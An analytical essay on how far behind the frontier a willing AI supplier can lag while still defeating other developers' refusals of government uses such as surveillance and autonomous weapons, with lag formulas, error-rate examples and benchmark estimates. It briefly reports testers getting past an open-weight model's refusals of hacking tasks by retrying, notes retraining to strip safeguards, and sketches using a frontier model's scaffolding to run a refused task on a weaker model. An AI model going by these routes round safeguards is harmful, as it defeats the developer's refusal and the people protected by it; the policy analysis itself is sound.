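# How far behind the frontier a willing AI supplier can lag and still defeat others' refusal

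## What does it mean to lag behind the frontier, and to defeat a refusal?

Companies that build large AI models sometimes refuse to let governments use them for certain purposes. Most of the argument so far has been over mass surveillance of citizens and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human taking part. In the simplest case, a government asks four companies for a model to use for one of these purposes. Three refuse and the fourth agrees, but its model is only about as good as the best models were eight months earlier. The three refusals make a difference only if the fourth company's model does the job badly, late, too expensively or not at all.

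Something close to this happened in early 2026, when the Pentagon asked four leading American developers (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) to permit use of their models for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic held out for exceptions on surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior official claimed that one of the other three had already accepted, and conceded that Anthropic's rivals were "just behind" for specialised government work.

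Whether private companies can check state power by refusing depends on how much it matters that a willing supplier's model is slightly behind the frontier. If a year-old model is good enough, a refusal restricts only the company that refuses, and any real limit has to come from law, courts or voters. If only the newest models are good enough, a handful of firms have something close to a veto for as long as they all refuse.

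### What a refusal consists of

A refusal is a developer's decision, through its usage policy or a contract, not to supply its model for a given government purpose. The usage policy is the set of rules that every customer accepts, and a contract can incorporate it unchanged. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, Anthropic's 2025 contract originally required the Pentagon to follow the company's usage policy like everyone else, and the Pentagon later asked to drop that requirement.

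Such a refusal withholds only one product. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, declined to allow the two uses. He also offered to help the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, move smoothly to another provider if it dropped Anthropic. The refusal therefore left the government free to do the same thing with someone else's model.

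Some developers back their usage rules with technical barriers. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a contract that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. The model runs only in the cloud, behind filters that OpenAI maintains, and not on devices in the field, where it could steer a weapon. Security-cleared OpenAI staff stay involved, and the company can terminate the contract if the government breaks its terms. OpenAI says other labs relied mainly on usage policies instead. Such policies work only if somebody can check compliance, which is hard on classified networks. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) also raises this problem.

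The OpenAI contract also shows why it is risky to sort companies into refusers and suppliers. It permits all lawful purposes, and its clause on autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or department policy already requires human control. OpenAI calls this a red line. A critic could call it conditional agreement, with conditions the government can loosen, although OpenAI maintains that the contract holds the department to today's laws and policies even if they change. Either way, it is safer to classify refusals by purpose, because the same firm can refuse one purpose and supply another.

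A model refusal, in which the software declines a single request, is different from a supplier's refusal. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, published a contract document in which the Pentagon sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that it rejected the wording and that the signed contract does not contain it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then told the reporter to disregard the confirmation. A developer can agree to a use and still supply a model that refuses requests for it, but the customer still has the model and can try to fix that defect.

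A government defeats a refusal when it gets the task done anyway, at a quality, cost and date it can accept. The quality need not be the best available. A model behind the frontier can even cost less to use. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, a later Chinese model that got about as far. The date depends on when a good enough substitute exists and on how long the government then takes to approve and install it.

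A refusal can be only partly defeated, since one that fails to stop a task may still delay it or make the result worse. In an older example, Google left Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to analyse drone footage with AI, in 2018 after a revolt among its engineers, but the work went on without it. By 2026 a Maven system built by the software firm Palantir was running on the military's classified networks, and Google had agreed to supply models for those networks.

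### Closed and open-weight models

A refusing developer's control over its model depends on who holds the weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Customers can use a closed model only through the developer or its partners, who can set conditions and cut off access. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, run them on their own computers and modify them.

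Open release is irreversible. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, explained in a 2024 report that the developer can no longer withdraw access or see what users do. Taking the file off a hosting site does little, because people who already have it can share it. The French company Mistral released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. AISI adds that user bans and monitoring no longer work, and the safeguards built into the weights are weak. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, refused some of the institute's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying a few more times.

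The remaining obstacle is the licence. Meta's terms for its Llama models forbade military use and espionage, but in 2024 Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a military assistant they had built on Llama 2. Some of them worked at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's main research academy. Meta said that any such use was unauthorised (Pomfret and Pang, 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*), but it had few ways to enforce its terms. A licence gives the developer a legal claim, but a state that ignores the claim still has the weights. Many newer models don't have even that restriction. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, classes GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 as open-weight with unrestricted use, so their developers haven't refused anyone.

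The line between closed and open models is less clear in classified settings than the definitions suggest. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April 2026 that it cannot see how the Pentagon uses its models once they are deployed and has no "kill switch" for them, even though Claude is a closed model by any ordinary definition. OpenAI's cloud arrangement is aimed at this weakness. If the filing is right, a developer that stops supplying a government may leave its last delivered model running there, giving the government another fallback, though one that gets older each month. Contracts and courts might forbid its use, but the developer could not physically prevent it.

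### How to count the months

The frontier is the set of the most capable AI models in existence at a given date. Outsiders can usually compare only publicly released models, so the word refers to those unless otherwise stated. The difference between the best released models and the best existing ones is not always small. Developers sometimes hold back their strongest systems, and governments sometimes get them early. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) notes that the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model before its public release.

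Lag is the time between the first frontier model to reach a given level of ability and the willing supplier's first model to reach it. To find it, take the follower's model, look back for the first frontier model that was as good, and count the months between the two releases. For a level of ability s,

lag(s) = D(s) − T(s),

where T(s) is the date the frontier first reached s and D(s) is the date the follower did. A worked case appears in *how far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and it passed certain scores on several tests. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 passed several of the same scores on 20 January 2025. The lag at those scores was about 4.3 months.

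Lag is the time a follower takes to match a score that a frontier model has already reached. It is easy to confuse with the follower's shortfall, which is how far it scores below the best model available. Suppose a frontier developer's model scores 50 on some test in January, and its successor scores 80 in June. If a follower releases a model that scores 50 in July, its lag is six months and its shortfall is 30 points. If the June model had scored only 55, the lag would still be six months, but the shortfall would be 5 points, which nobody would notice for many purposes.

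The six-month figure also doesn't predict when the follower will reach 80. The lag at that level will be three months if the follower gets there in September, or twelve if it gets there the following June. The LessWrong analysis calls this the forward-looking question and says that only the backward-looking one can be answered today. The forward-looking answer would be much more useful to a government deciding whether to wait for a willing supplier, but the government has to guess it from past lags.

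The same thing happens with real scores. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a composite index of AI tests in June 2026, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. By then, the best closed model scored 60.

Published figures also depend on what counts as catching up. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model and finds the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. As worded, this measures the lag from when the frontier moved past the follower's level, while the definition above measures it from when the frontier first reached that level. In the invented example, Epoch AI's method would give a lag of about one month in July instead of six. Averaging over days lengthens the measured lag, because the follower's model keeps ageing until its next release. The "not significantly better"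 test is lenient and shortens it. Epoch AI's average for early 2026 was four months, but it rises to six if the open-weight model's estimated score must actually be higher.

Lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its own estimates of the lag for open-weight models, which range from about three months on general ability in 2025 to six or seven on hacking in October 2026. A company can be at the frontier in general and behind on the one thing a government wants, so the lag that matters is the one on the task the developer refused. Insiders told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok might need months to come close to Anthropic's model for warfare. The insiders were anonymous, and their case, as excerpted, rests on no published test.

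### Who the willing supplier can be

A willing supplier is any source of a usable model that comes without the refused condition. The most obvious one is a rival frontier developer, whose lag may be close to zero. The Pentagon sought several, and in May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies to work on its classified networks. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that by September it had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael argued for having several suppliers partly on the grounds that the lead changes hands every month or so, and a military tied to one developer is stuck if that developer falls behind.

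Not all eight companies are substitutes, though. Michael told CNBC that the department had signed open-source companies, proprietary model companies and infrastructure companies, and named Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as examples of the last group. The infrastructure companies mainly provide the computers that run other firms' models.

A second-tier company, which builds its own models but not the best ones, may want the government's business more than a frontier developer does, but it may not have a usable model. Reflection, a startup backed by the chipmaker NVIDIA, was among the eight, and eWeek's *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* noted that it had not yet released a model publicly. Until it does, outsiders cannot measure how far it lags behind the frontier.

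A downloadable model needs nobody's agreement at the time of use, so a government could still use the best open-weight model even if every closed developer in the world refused. That model's lag behind the frontier therefore sets a rough upper limit on how long a unanimous refusal can delay a task, provided the government has the computers to run the model and is willing to trust it. Trust is a real concern for Western militaries because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Defense One (2026) reported that the leading closed models are unreliable for troops in the field because they need a connection to the cloud. For some jobs, a weaker model that runs on local hardware is therefore more useful than a stronger one that needs the cloud.

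The last possibility is a government's own laboratory. Training a frontier model from scratch is a very large undertaking. eWeek's *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute* quotes the Pentagon on putting models into "government-owned environments", but this concerns where commercial models run, not who trains them. Adapting a downloaded model is far easier. ChatBIT's makers, for example, started from a version of Llama 2 that was about a year old by the time they described their work, and added some 100,000 military dialogue records. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called that "a drop in the ocean" and doubted that it added much ability. A laboratory that adapts a downloaded model lags the frontier by as much as that model does, plus the months it spends on adaptation.

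## When is an older model good enough for a government's purpose?

A willing supplier behind the frontier, including a government laboratory that adapts a downloaded model, can only offer something older or weaker. How much this matters depends on the job. If an agency wants its incoming letters sorted by subject, waiting for the supplier to catch up only delays the work. But an agency that wants to break into a well-guarded network may have lost its chance by then.

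Some notation keeps these cases apart. Let F(t) be frontier ability at date t on the task the developer refused, and let S(t) be the willing supplier's ability on the same task. If the supplier lags by L months, then

S(t) = F(t − L).

This treats the lag as constant, but it varies with the task and the level of ability. AISI found the same open-weight model four months behind on short hacking exercises and almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks.

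### Threshold tasks and the tolerable lag

A threshold task needs a set level of ability, above which a better model adds little. Suppose the frontier first reaches that level at date T. The supplier gets there L months later. The government then needs another D months, the switching time, to approve, install and learn the new model, so it can do the task from T + L + D onwards. If the question is whether it can do so by some date X, the supplier defeats the refusal when

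L ≤ X − T − D.

The right-hand side is the tolerable lag. It equals the age of the ability at date X, less the switching time.

Suppose frontier models could first do a task in August 2025, and we judge the refusal in December 2026, when the ability is 16 months old. If the government can switch models overnight, a supplier up to 16 months behind is good enough. If switching takes seven months, roughly what the Pentagon had needed by September 2026 to move most of its classified work off Anthropic's models, the tolerable lag falls to nine months.

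| Supplier's lag | Usable from, if D = 0 | Usable from, if D = 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| 9 months | May 2026 | December 2026 |
| 12 months | August 2026 | March 2027 |
| 16 months | December 2026 | July 2027 |

The tolerable lag, X − T − D, grows by one month every month, so a refusal can delay a threshold task but cannot prevent it unless the suppliers behind the frontier stop improving before they reach the required level. The tolerable lag can be negative for very new abilities. If a frontier model first did a task in October 2026, the tolerable lag in December is 2 − 7 = −5 months, and even a supplier level with the frontier could not have its new model in service yet. D is close to zero for a government that already runs several companies' models and can take their updates quickly.

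The formula gives the date on which the government can do the task. The refusal may cause only part of the wait until then, because the refusing developer's model would also have taken time to install. If installation takes D months for either model, the refusal delays the government by L months. If the refusing developer's model was already running on government networks, the delay is L + D months.

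At any given time, a refusal affects only the threshold tasks that frontier models can do and the willing supplier's model cannot. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates this range for software work, where tasks are usually measured by how long they take a skilled person. Closed models could do tasks between about eight and twelve hours long that open-weight models could not, while both could do shorter tasks and neither could do longer ones. The twelve-hour figure counts a task as achievable if the model succeeds half the time, which is too low a standard for many official uses. The range also moves up with each release.

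### Competitive tasks

Other tasks pit the government against somebody whose tools are also improving. Suppose that the better-equipped side always wins and that the opponent works with models M months behind the frontier. The government, counting its switching time, works with models L + D months behind. It therefore needs

L + D < M.

The government's supplier can't lag at all if the opponent uses the newest models. If the opponent is a year behind and D is seven months, the supplier can lag by just under five months. Waiting doesn't help, because the opponent's models improve along with the government's.

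A refusal can also widen the gap between the attacker's model and the defender's, because a developer that won't help a government break into networks may still sell the same model to the people who defend those networks.

Whether an older model is good enough for hacking depends largely on whether the target has patched. Suppose a defender fixes a flaw P months after frontier models can first find it. An attacker whose model lags by L months can use the flaw only if L + D < P, so the tolerable lag is P − D. AISI similarly describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders with access to the closed ones. A bank that finds and fixes its flaws within weeks is out of reach for a supplier four months behind, but hacking a small charity that never updates its phones is in effect a threshold task, which such a supplier can still manage.

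AISI's tests resemble an attack on the charity more than one on the bank. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the attacking model was not penalized for setting off alarms. A model that does well in these tests may do much worse against a target with active defenders.

Opponents can also adapt without touching any software. People who suspect a model is reading their public posts can move to private channels or start using slang, and the government then has to keep up. Surveillance is closer to a threshold task when the people being watched don't know about it.

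### Graded tasks

In a graded task every gain in ability adds some value, so a weaker model does the job worse but still does it. If V is the value of the work as a function of the model's ability, the lag costs

V(F(t)) − V(F(t − L))

for as long as it lasts. The cost therefore depends on the supplier's shortfall, not on the number of months alone.

Hilbig (2026), in *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, tested nine models on 34 classification tasks from political science, such as judging the tone of a text or the position it takes. Five of the nine were open-weight models small enough to run on a laptop. Hilbig scored them by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's flags that are correct with the share of the items it should flag that it does flag.

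On the simplest tasks, the best laptop model averaged 0.735 and the best commercial model 0.740. On tasks with many categories, or several answers per text, the averages were 0.555 and 0.605. Across all 34 tasks, the commercial lead averaged 0.015, and a laptop model tied or won on nine. These comparisons use the model of each kind that turned out best, which a buyer couldn't know in advance. Several of the datasets are public, so the models may have seen some answers in training.

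A government may well choose the weaker model to save money, even if nobody refuses. In Hilbig's test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would have cost about $71 for 16,425 answers and averaged 0.660, while the much smaller GPT-5.4-nano cost about $4 and averaged 0.632. For a thousand times as many texts, GPT-5.5 would cost about $71,000 and GPT-5.4-nano about $4,000. Processing a whole country's messages would cost even more.

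The gap is wider on open-ended professional work. Mozilla reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 led Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, by 92 points on a test that uses Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Under the standard Elo formula, Fable 5's work would be judged better in about 63% of head-to-head comparisons, and K3's in the rest. A government that relied on K3 would accept a real loss of quality, but the gap would hardly stop it from using the model.

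### How many errors a government will accept

A graded task becomes a threshold task once an agency decides how many errors it will accept, and that decision also sets T. Suppose frontier models got a task wrong 20% of the time in June 2024 and 5% of the time in June 2026. In December 2026, ignoring switching time, an agency that accepts a 20% error rate can use a supplier up to 30 months behind the frontier, while one that accepts only 5% can use a supplier up to six months behind. If switching takes seven months, these limits fall to 23 months and minus one month.

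Britain's Home Office has accepted a fairly high error rate from an older model in asylum cases. According to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, the ministry gave all asylum caseworkers a tool in April 2026 that summarises applicants' interviews. The tool runs on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was almost two years old by then. In the ministry's pilot, 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or incomplete. Its experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 45 of 203 checked summaries (22%) failed.

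Open Rights Group campaigns to remove AI from immigration decisions, and caseworkers, not the model, decide the claims. Still, the Home Office went ahead with this model even though OpenAI had far better ones by April 2026. Applicants aren't told that an AI has summarised their case, which makes it hard for them to complain about a mistake.

A government in a hurry can also tolerate more errors. In June 2025, ProPublica reported that an engineer at DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, had written a tool in two days to find Department of Veterans Affairs contracts to cancel. He used older OpenAI models because those were the ones available through the department. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It also valued over a thousand at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000.

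The age of the models explains only part of this, because the tool read only about the first 2,500 words of each contract. The engineer said nobody should simply follow his code's output, and the department said its staff reviewed every cancellation several times. An agency can get some use out of a poor model if people review its output.

The agency's tolerance is likely to be too high when other people pay for its mistakes. Suppose a correct flag gains the agency an amount b, and a wrong one costs somebody c. If a share p of the flags is correct, flagging does more good than harm when pb > (1 − p)c, which means

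p > c / (b + c).

If b and c are equal and the agency bears all of c, more than half of the flags must be correct for it to come out ahead. If it bears only a tenth of c, that threshold falls to 9%.

A British benefits case from 2025, which used simple data matching and no language model, falls between those two figures. The tax authority, HMRC, used travel records to find parents who had moved abroad and were still claiming Child Benefit, and stopped their payments while it asked for proof of residence. HMRC had dropped an early check against payroll records that removed 12% of the matches in the pilot.

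According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and confirmed that 38% of the cases were ineligible. Another 59% were eligible or dropped out after payroll checks. HMRC estimated gross savings of £60 million. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about £63 each.

HMRC did suffer some of the consequences. It handled over 22,500 calls, apologised, faced Parliament and the press, and brought back the payroll check. But it changed course because families complained when they noticed that their money had stopped. People wrongly flagged by a secret surveillance programme may never find out, so a similar correction is much less likely.

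### Making an older model do a newer model's work

A government can improve a willing supplier's model without waiting for the next one. If the improvement is worth A months of frontier progress on the task, the effective lag is L − A, and the condition for a threshold task becomes

L − A ≤ X − T − D,

with any time spent on the improvement counted in D. For a competitive task this helps less, because the opponent can do the same. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, distinguish gains from more computing per query, gains from better systems around the model, and gains from assets that the developer doesn't have, such as classified data. They worry that safety tests done before release will miss such gains. A refusing developer has a similar problem, since it controls none of them.

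Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task, has produced the most striking results. In four papers, small fine-tuned models beat much larger commercial models that had received only a prompt. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (Meher, 2026) tested models on sorting reports of terrorist incidents into nine types of attack. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) tested them on sorting documents by the kind of sensitive information they held. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (Christou and Tsoumakas, 2026) had models extract relationships between people, places and organisations from text, and *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) covers two further collections of documents.

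| Task | Specially trained model | Best commercial model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorist incidents (Meher) | ConfliBERT, 110 million weights: 79.7% | Gemini 3 Flash: 65.9% |
| Sensitive documents (Dobrovolskyi) | Qwen 3.5, 27 billion: 95.0% | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4: 79.9% |
| Relationships in text (Christou and Tsoumakas) | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion: 0.83 | GPT-5.4: 0.69 |
| Two document collections (*Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs*) | Llama 3.2, 3 billion: 0.860 and 0.785 | Claude Opus 4.6: 0.823 and 0.752 |

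The margins probably overstate the small models' advantage. Meher tested the commercial companies' cheaper models, and in the first three comparisons the commercial models got instructions but no worked examples. When Claude Opus 4.6 got five examples in its prompt, the small model's lead was under four points. In Dobrovolskyi's main test, the Qwen model scored 86.3% before fine-tuning, higher than every commercial model, so fine-tuning can't account for the whole margin. On 500 documents from outside sources, the lead over the best commercial model shrank to about seven points. On one set of medical transcripts excluded from the training, the tuned model scored 82%, while the untuned Qwen and the three commercial models in that comparison all scored 100%.

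Even if the true result is a draw, that is enough to defeat a refusal. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 both date from 2024, and ConfliBERT belongs to a model family that dates from 2018.

Each of these tasks has a fixed set of answers and plenty of labelled examples. Meher fine-tuned a freely available model on 170,623 past incidents, which took about four hours on one chip and cost $5 to $15, and the fine-tuned model beat every commercial model in the test. Governments hold a lot of similar data, such as decades of decided tax and benefit cases. But Meher's models were unreliable on rare categories such as hijackings, which made up 0.4% of the test incidents. An agency looking for terrorist plots in ordinary people's messages has an extreme form of this problem, because it has very few real plots to train on.

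The software around a model also matters, because it lets the model use tools, try again after a failure and check its work. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI models built such software for GPT-5.4-mini. The mini model's average accuracy was 0.488 without the software, which raised it by an average of 0.275. With the best software, the mini model beat the full GPT-5.4 running without any on all four tests. This suggests that a government allowed to use a frontier model for ordinary programming could get around a refusal by having that model build the software and then running the refused task on a weaker model.

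The software around a model can only partly make up for the model's weaknesses. *AI4AI at Test-Time* finds that weakness remains where the reasoning can't be reduced to a fixed procedure. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects results on a standard software-repair test, where GPT-4o solved between 23.2% and 38.8% of the problems, depending on the software around it. Even its best result was below the 49.0% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the same year, reached with its own tools.

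It is still unclear whether better software narrows or widens the gap between old and new models. *Beyond the Model* (2026) reports that a more elaborate setup added about six points for one Qwen model and only 2.67 for a stronger successor. That pattern would help older models catch up, but in another family of models the gains did not shrink smoothly as the models got stronger. Goemans and colleagues agree that simple additions help strong models less, but they expect complex systems with many tools to help strong models more. If they are right, lagging suppliers can use better software to catch up on simple jobs but will fall further behind on long ones.

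Finally, a government can use more computing on each query by letting the model reason for longer or make several attempts. Goemans and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a better model overall, on several well-known tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text to reach its answers. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) assumes, as a simplification, that doubling the computing per query makes up for halving the computing used in training. Under that assumption the returns diminish, because making up for each further halving takes twice as much extra computing per query as the last.

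Open-weight models are often cheap enough to run several times on the same task. By AISI's estimates for hacking tasks that both models solved every time, two attempts with GLM-5.2 cost less than one with Claude Opus 4.6. Repeated attempts work well for one important investigation but are a much heavier burden for a programme that runs a query on every citizen every day.

### What makes the lag longer in practice

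Security approval mostly adds to D. It can also leave an agency with old models for long periods, as at Veterans Affairs. Private buyers have similar trouble with models they host themselves. In a developer survey that Mozilla reports, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Of the respondents, 26% named security, privacy or compliance as an obstacle, 27% named the cost of infrastructure, and 17% said the models weren't good enough.

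Scarce chips raise L because an agency that can't run the best open-weight model has to use a smaller one. By Mozilla's figures, the best model that fits on a single server scores ten points below the top of a general index of ability, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. The best open model of any size trails the closed leader by only three points. An agency with one server and no cloud therefore loses more ability to its hardware than to the refusal.

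Similarly, a Western government that distrusts Chinese models and rules them out has to measure L from the best model it will accept. That model could be much older, but Mozilla notes that a major American laboratory had recently resumed releasing open weights, and that the US government had considered banning open models and decided against it.

### The foreign availability test

American export law has a test for much the same question. The United States restricts some exports on national security grounds, and an exporter who loses a sale can object that the buyer will get an equivalent elsewhere. Part 768 of the export regulations (15 CFR), the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, sets out the procedure. The Secretary of Commerce decides whether the buyer's country can in fact obtain a substitute of comparable quality from outside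 American jurisdiction, in sufficient quantity to make the control ineffective. If so, the Secretary normally lifts the control or grants the licence.

Under the rules, comparable quality depends on function, performance thresholds, service life and any other attribute relevant to the purpose of the control, and does not require equal quality. A willing supplier's model would pass a similar test if it could do the refused task, however low it ranked.

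Sufficient quantity also depends on the purpose. For a country that the rules treat as an adversary, a sufficient quantity is enough to meet its military needs, so that American exports would add little. With AI models, the scarce resource is computing power, since anyone can copy the weights. A single server might be enough for a team of analysts but far too little for a programme that covers a whole population.

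The bureau's list of useful evidence would also apply to AI models. It includes sales contracts, statements from users and comparisons by independent laboratories, and under the rules, one item is rarely enough. By that standard, a good benchmark score alone would not show that a substitute exists, and a model that a company has only promised would not count.

The comparison fails on timing because the Secretary has four months to rule on an exporter's claim, about as long as some estimates of the entire lag behind the frontier. A finding that no substitute exists could be out of date on the day it appears. The bureau can reopen a case when conditions change, but the procedure suits goods that improve slowly. Parts of the text are so old that they still list Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all now NATO members, as controlled countries.

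The rules also count only foreign sources, but the most likely substitute for an American developer that refuses is another American developer. The President can keep a control in place for six months despite a foreign substitute, or up to 18 months if talks are making progress. During that time the government tries to persuade the source country to stop supplying the substitute, while a company that refuses has no such power over its rivals.

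The biggest difference between an export control and a developer's refusal is what follows from finding that a substitute exists. The rules generally end an export control in that case, because it has lost its purpose if buyers can get the same thing elsewhere. A developer may still have reasons to refuse that don't depend on stopping the government, such as not wanting to take part. Export law leaves some room for such reasons, because the Secretary can still deny a licence on foreign policy grounds after finding a substitute.

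## How many months behind are the followers?

Estimates of the followers' lag in general ability range from about three to ten months. Most concern open-weight models, the fallback if every closed developer refuses. The estimates differ mainly because testers use different tests and rules for deciding when a follower has caught up.

### The main estimates

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the frontier by an average of three months, or about 7 points, since January 2023. The average lag of four months that it found for early 2026 corresponds to 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

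Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. The lag is much shorter than that, partly because Epoch AI's rule for catching up is lenient. Each model's score is uncertain, so Epoch AI redraws its test results at random many times, repeating some and leaving out others, and recalculates every score each time. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an older closed model if it scores higher in at least 5% of the redraws.

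The rule makes a large difference for Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 151.6 in April 2026, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). By score alone, it was at least five months behind. But the uncertainty interval for its score, 148.4 to 159.3, includes the score of GPT-5.4 Pro, a closed model released less than seven weeks earlier.

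The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a longer lag when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It put the model about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. An American agency might want to find an American lead, but CAISI committed to its set of tests in advance, while DeepSeek chose which results to publish.

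The next leading open-weight model did better. Z.ai, another Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Z.ai itself placed the model between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, which would make it at most two months behind there.

The LessWrong analysis of open models, the source of the earlier example of o1-preview and R1, measures the lag separately on each of 17 benchmarks, at steps of five percentage points on most of them. From about 110 measurements, it estimates a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on held-out benchmarks, whose questions testers keep private so that developers can't train on them.

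Those figures required a lot of judgement. Few benchmarks include every model, so the analysts had to decide, with an AI model's help, whether an untested model would have crossed a step sooner. Several of the held-out benchmarks were not fully private. Testers who want to keep their questions secret tend to run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is.

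*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest count, which dates from 3 December 2026. It uses the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

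### How CAISI compares models

CAISI borrows a method called item response theory from school testing. Examiners use it to estimate the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together, from the record of who answered what correctly. CAISI treats the models as students and the benchmark tasks as questions. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

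A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), come to e^(θ − δ). When two models try the same task, its difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI scales its ratings so that 400 points mean ten times the odds and 200 points about three times (the square root of ten). For two models rated R₁ and R₂,

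odds ratio = 10^((R₁ − R₂) / 400).

In the May 2026 results, GPT-5.5 had a rating of 1260, Opus 4.6 had 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro means that its odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's (10^(460/400)), however hard the task is. If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance.

| V4 Pro's chance of solving a task | Opus 4.6's chance | GPT-5.5's chance |
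|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 12% |
| 10% | 26% | 61% |
| 50% | 76% | 93% |
| 95% | 98% | 99.6% |

For the same lag in months, a government that already gets 95% of a job right with V4 Pro would gain less than five percentage points by moving to GPT-5.5, but it would gain 51 points on a task that V4 Pro completes 10% of the time.

To turn points into months, CAISI fits a straight line to the ratings of frontier models by release date. A rough version uses only two models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If GPT-5 was level with V4 Pro, the American frontier gained 460 points in the eight and a half months between the two releases, or about 54 points a month. At that rate, a frontier model's odds of solving a given task triple about every four months.

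The method assumes that one number describes a model's ability at everything. Calculated from average scores, GPT-5.5's odds of success were about five times V4 Pro's on a set of hacking challenges, but only one and a half times on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software repair. Using averages always shrinks the ratio somewhat, because a benchmark includes tasks that both models nearly always solve and others that both nearly always fail, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the two tests. V4 Pro's lag is likely shorter than eight months in software repair and longer in hacking.

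According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, the Progress Index is also an item-response estimate. The difference between Raschka's estimate of three months and CAISI's of eight therefore comes more from the models and tests they used than from their statistical methods.

### Why the estimates differ

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 92.9%. On PortBench, a held-out test that has models rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%.

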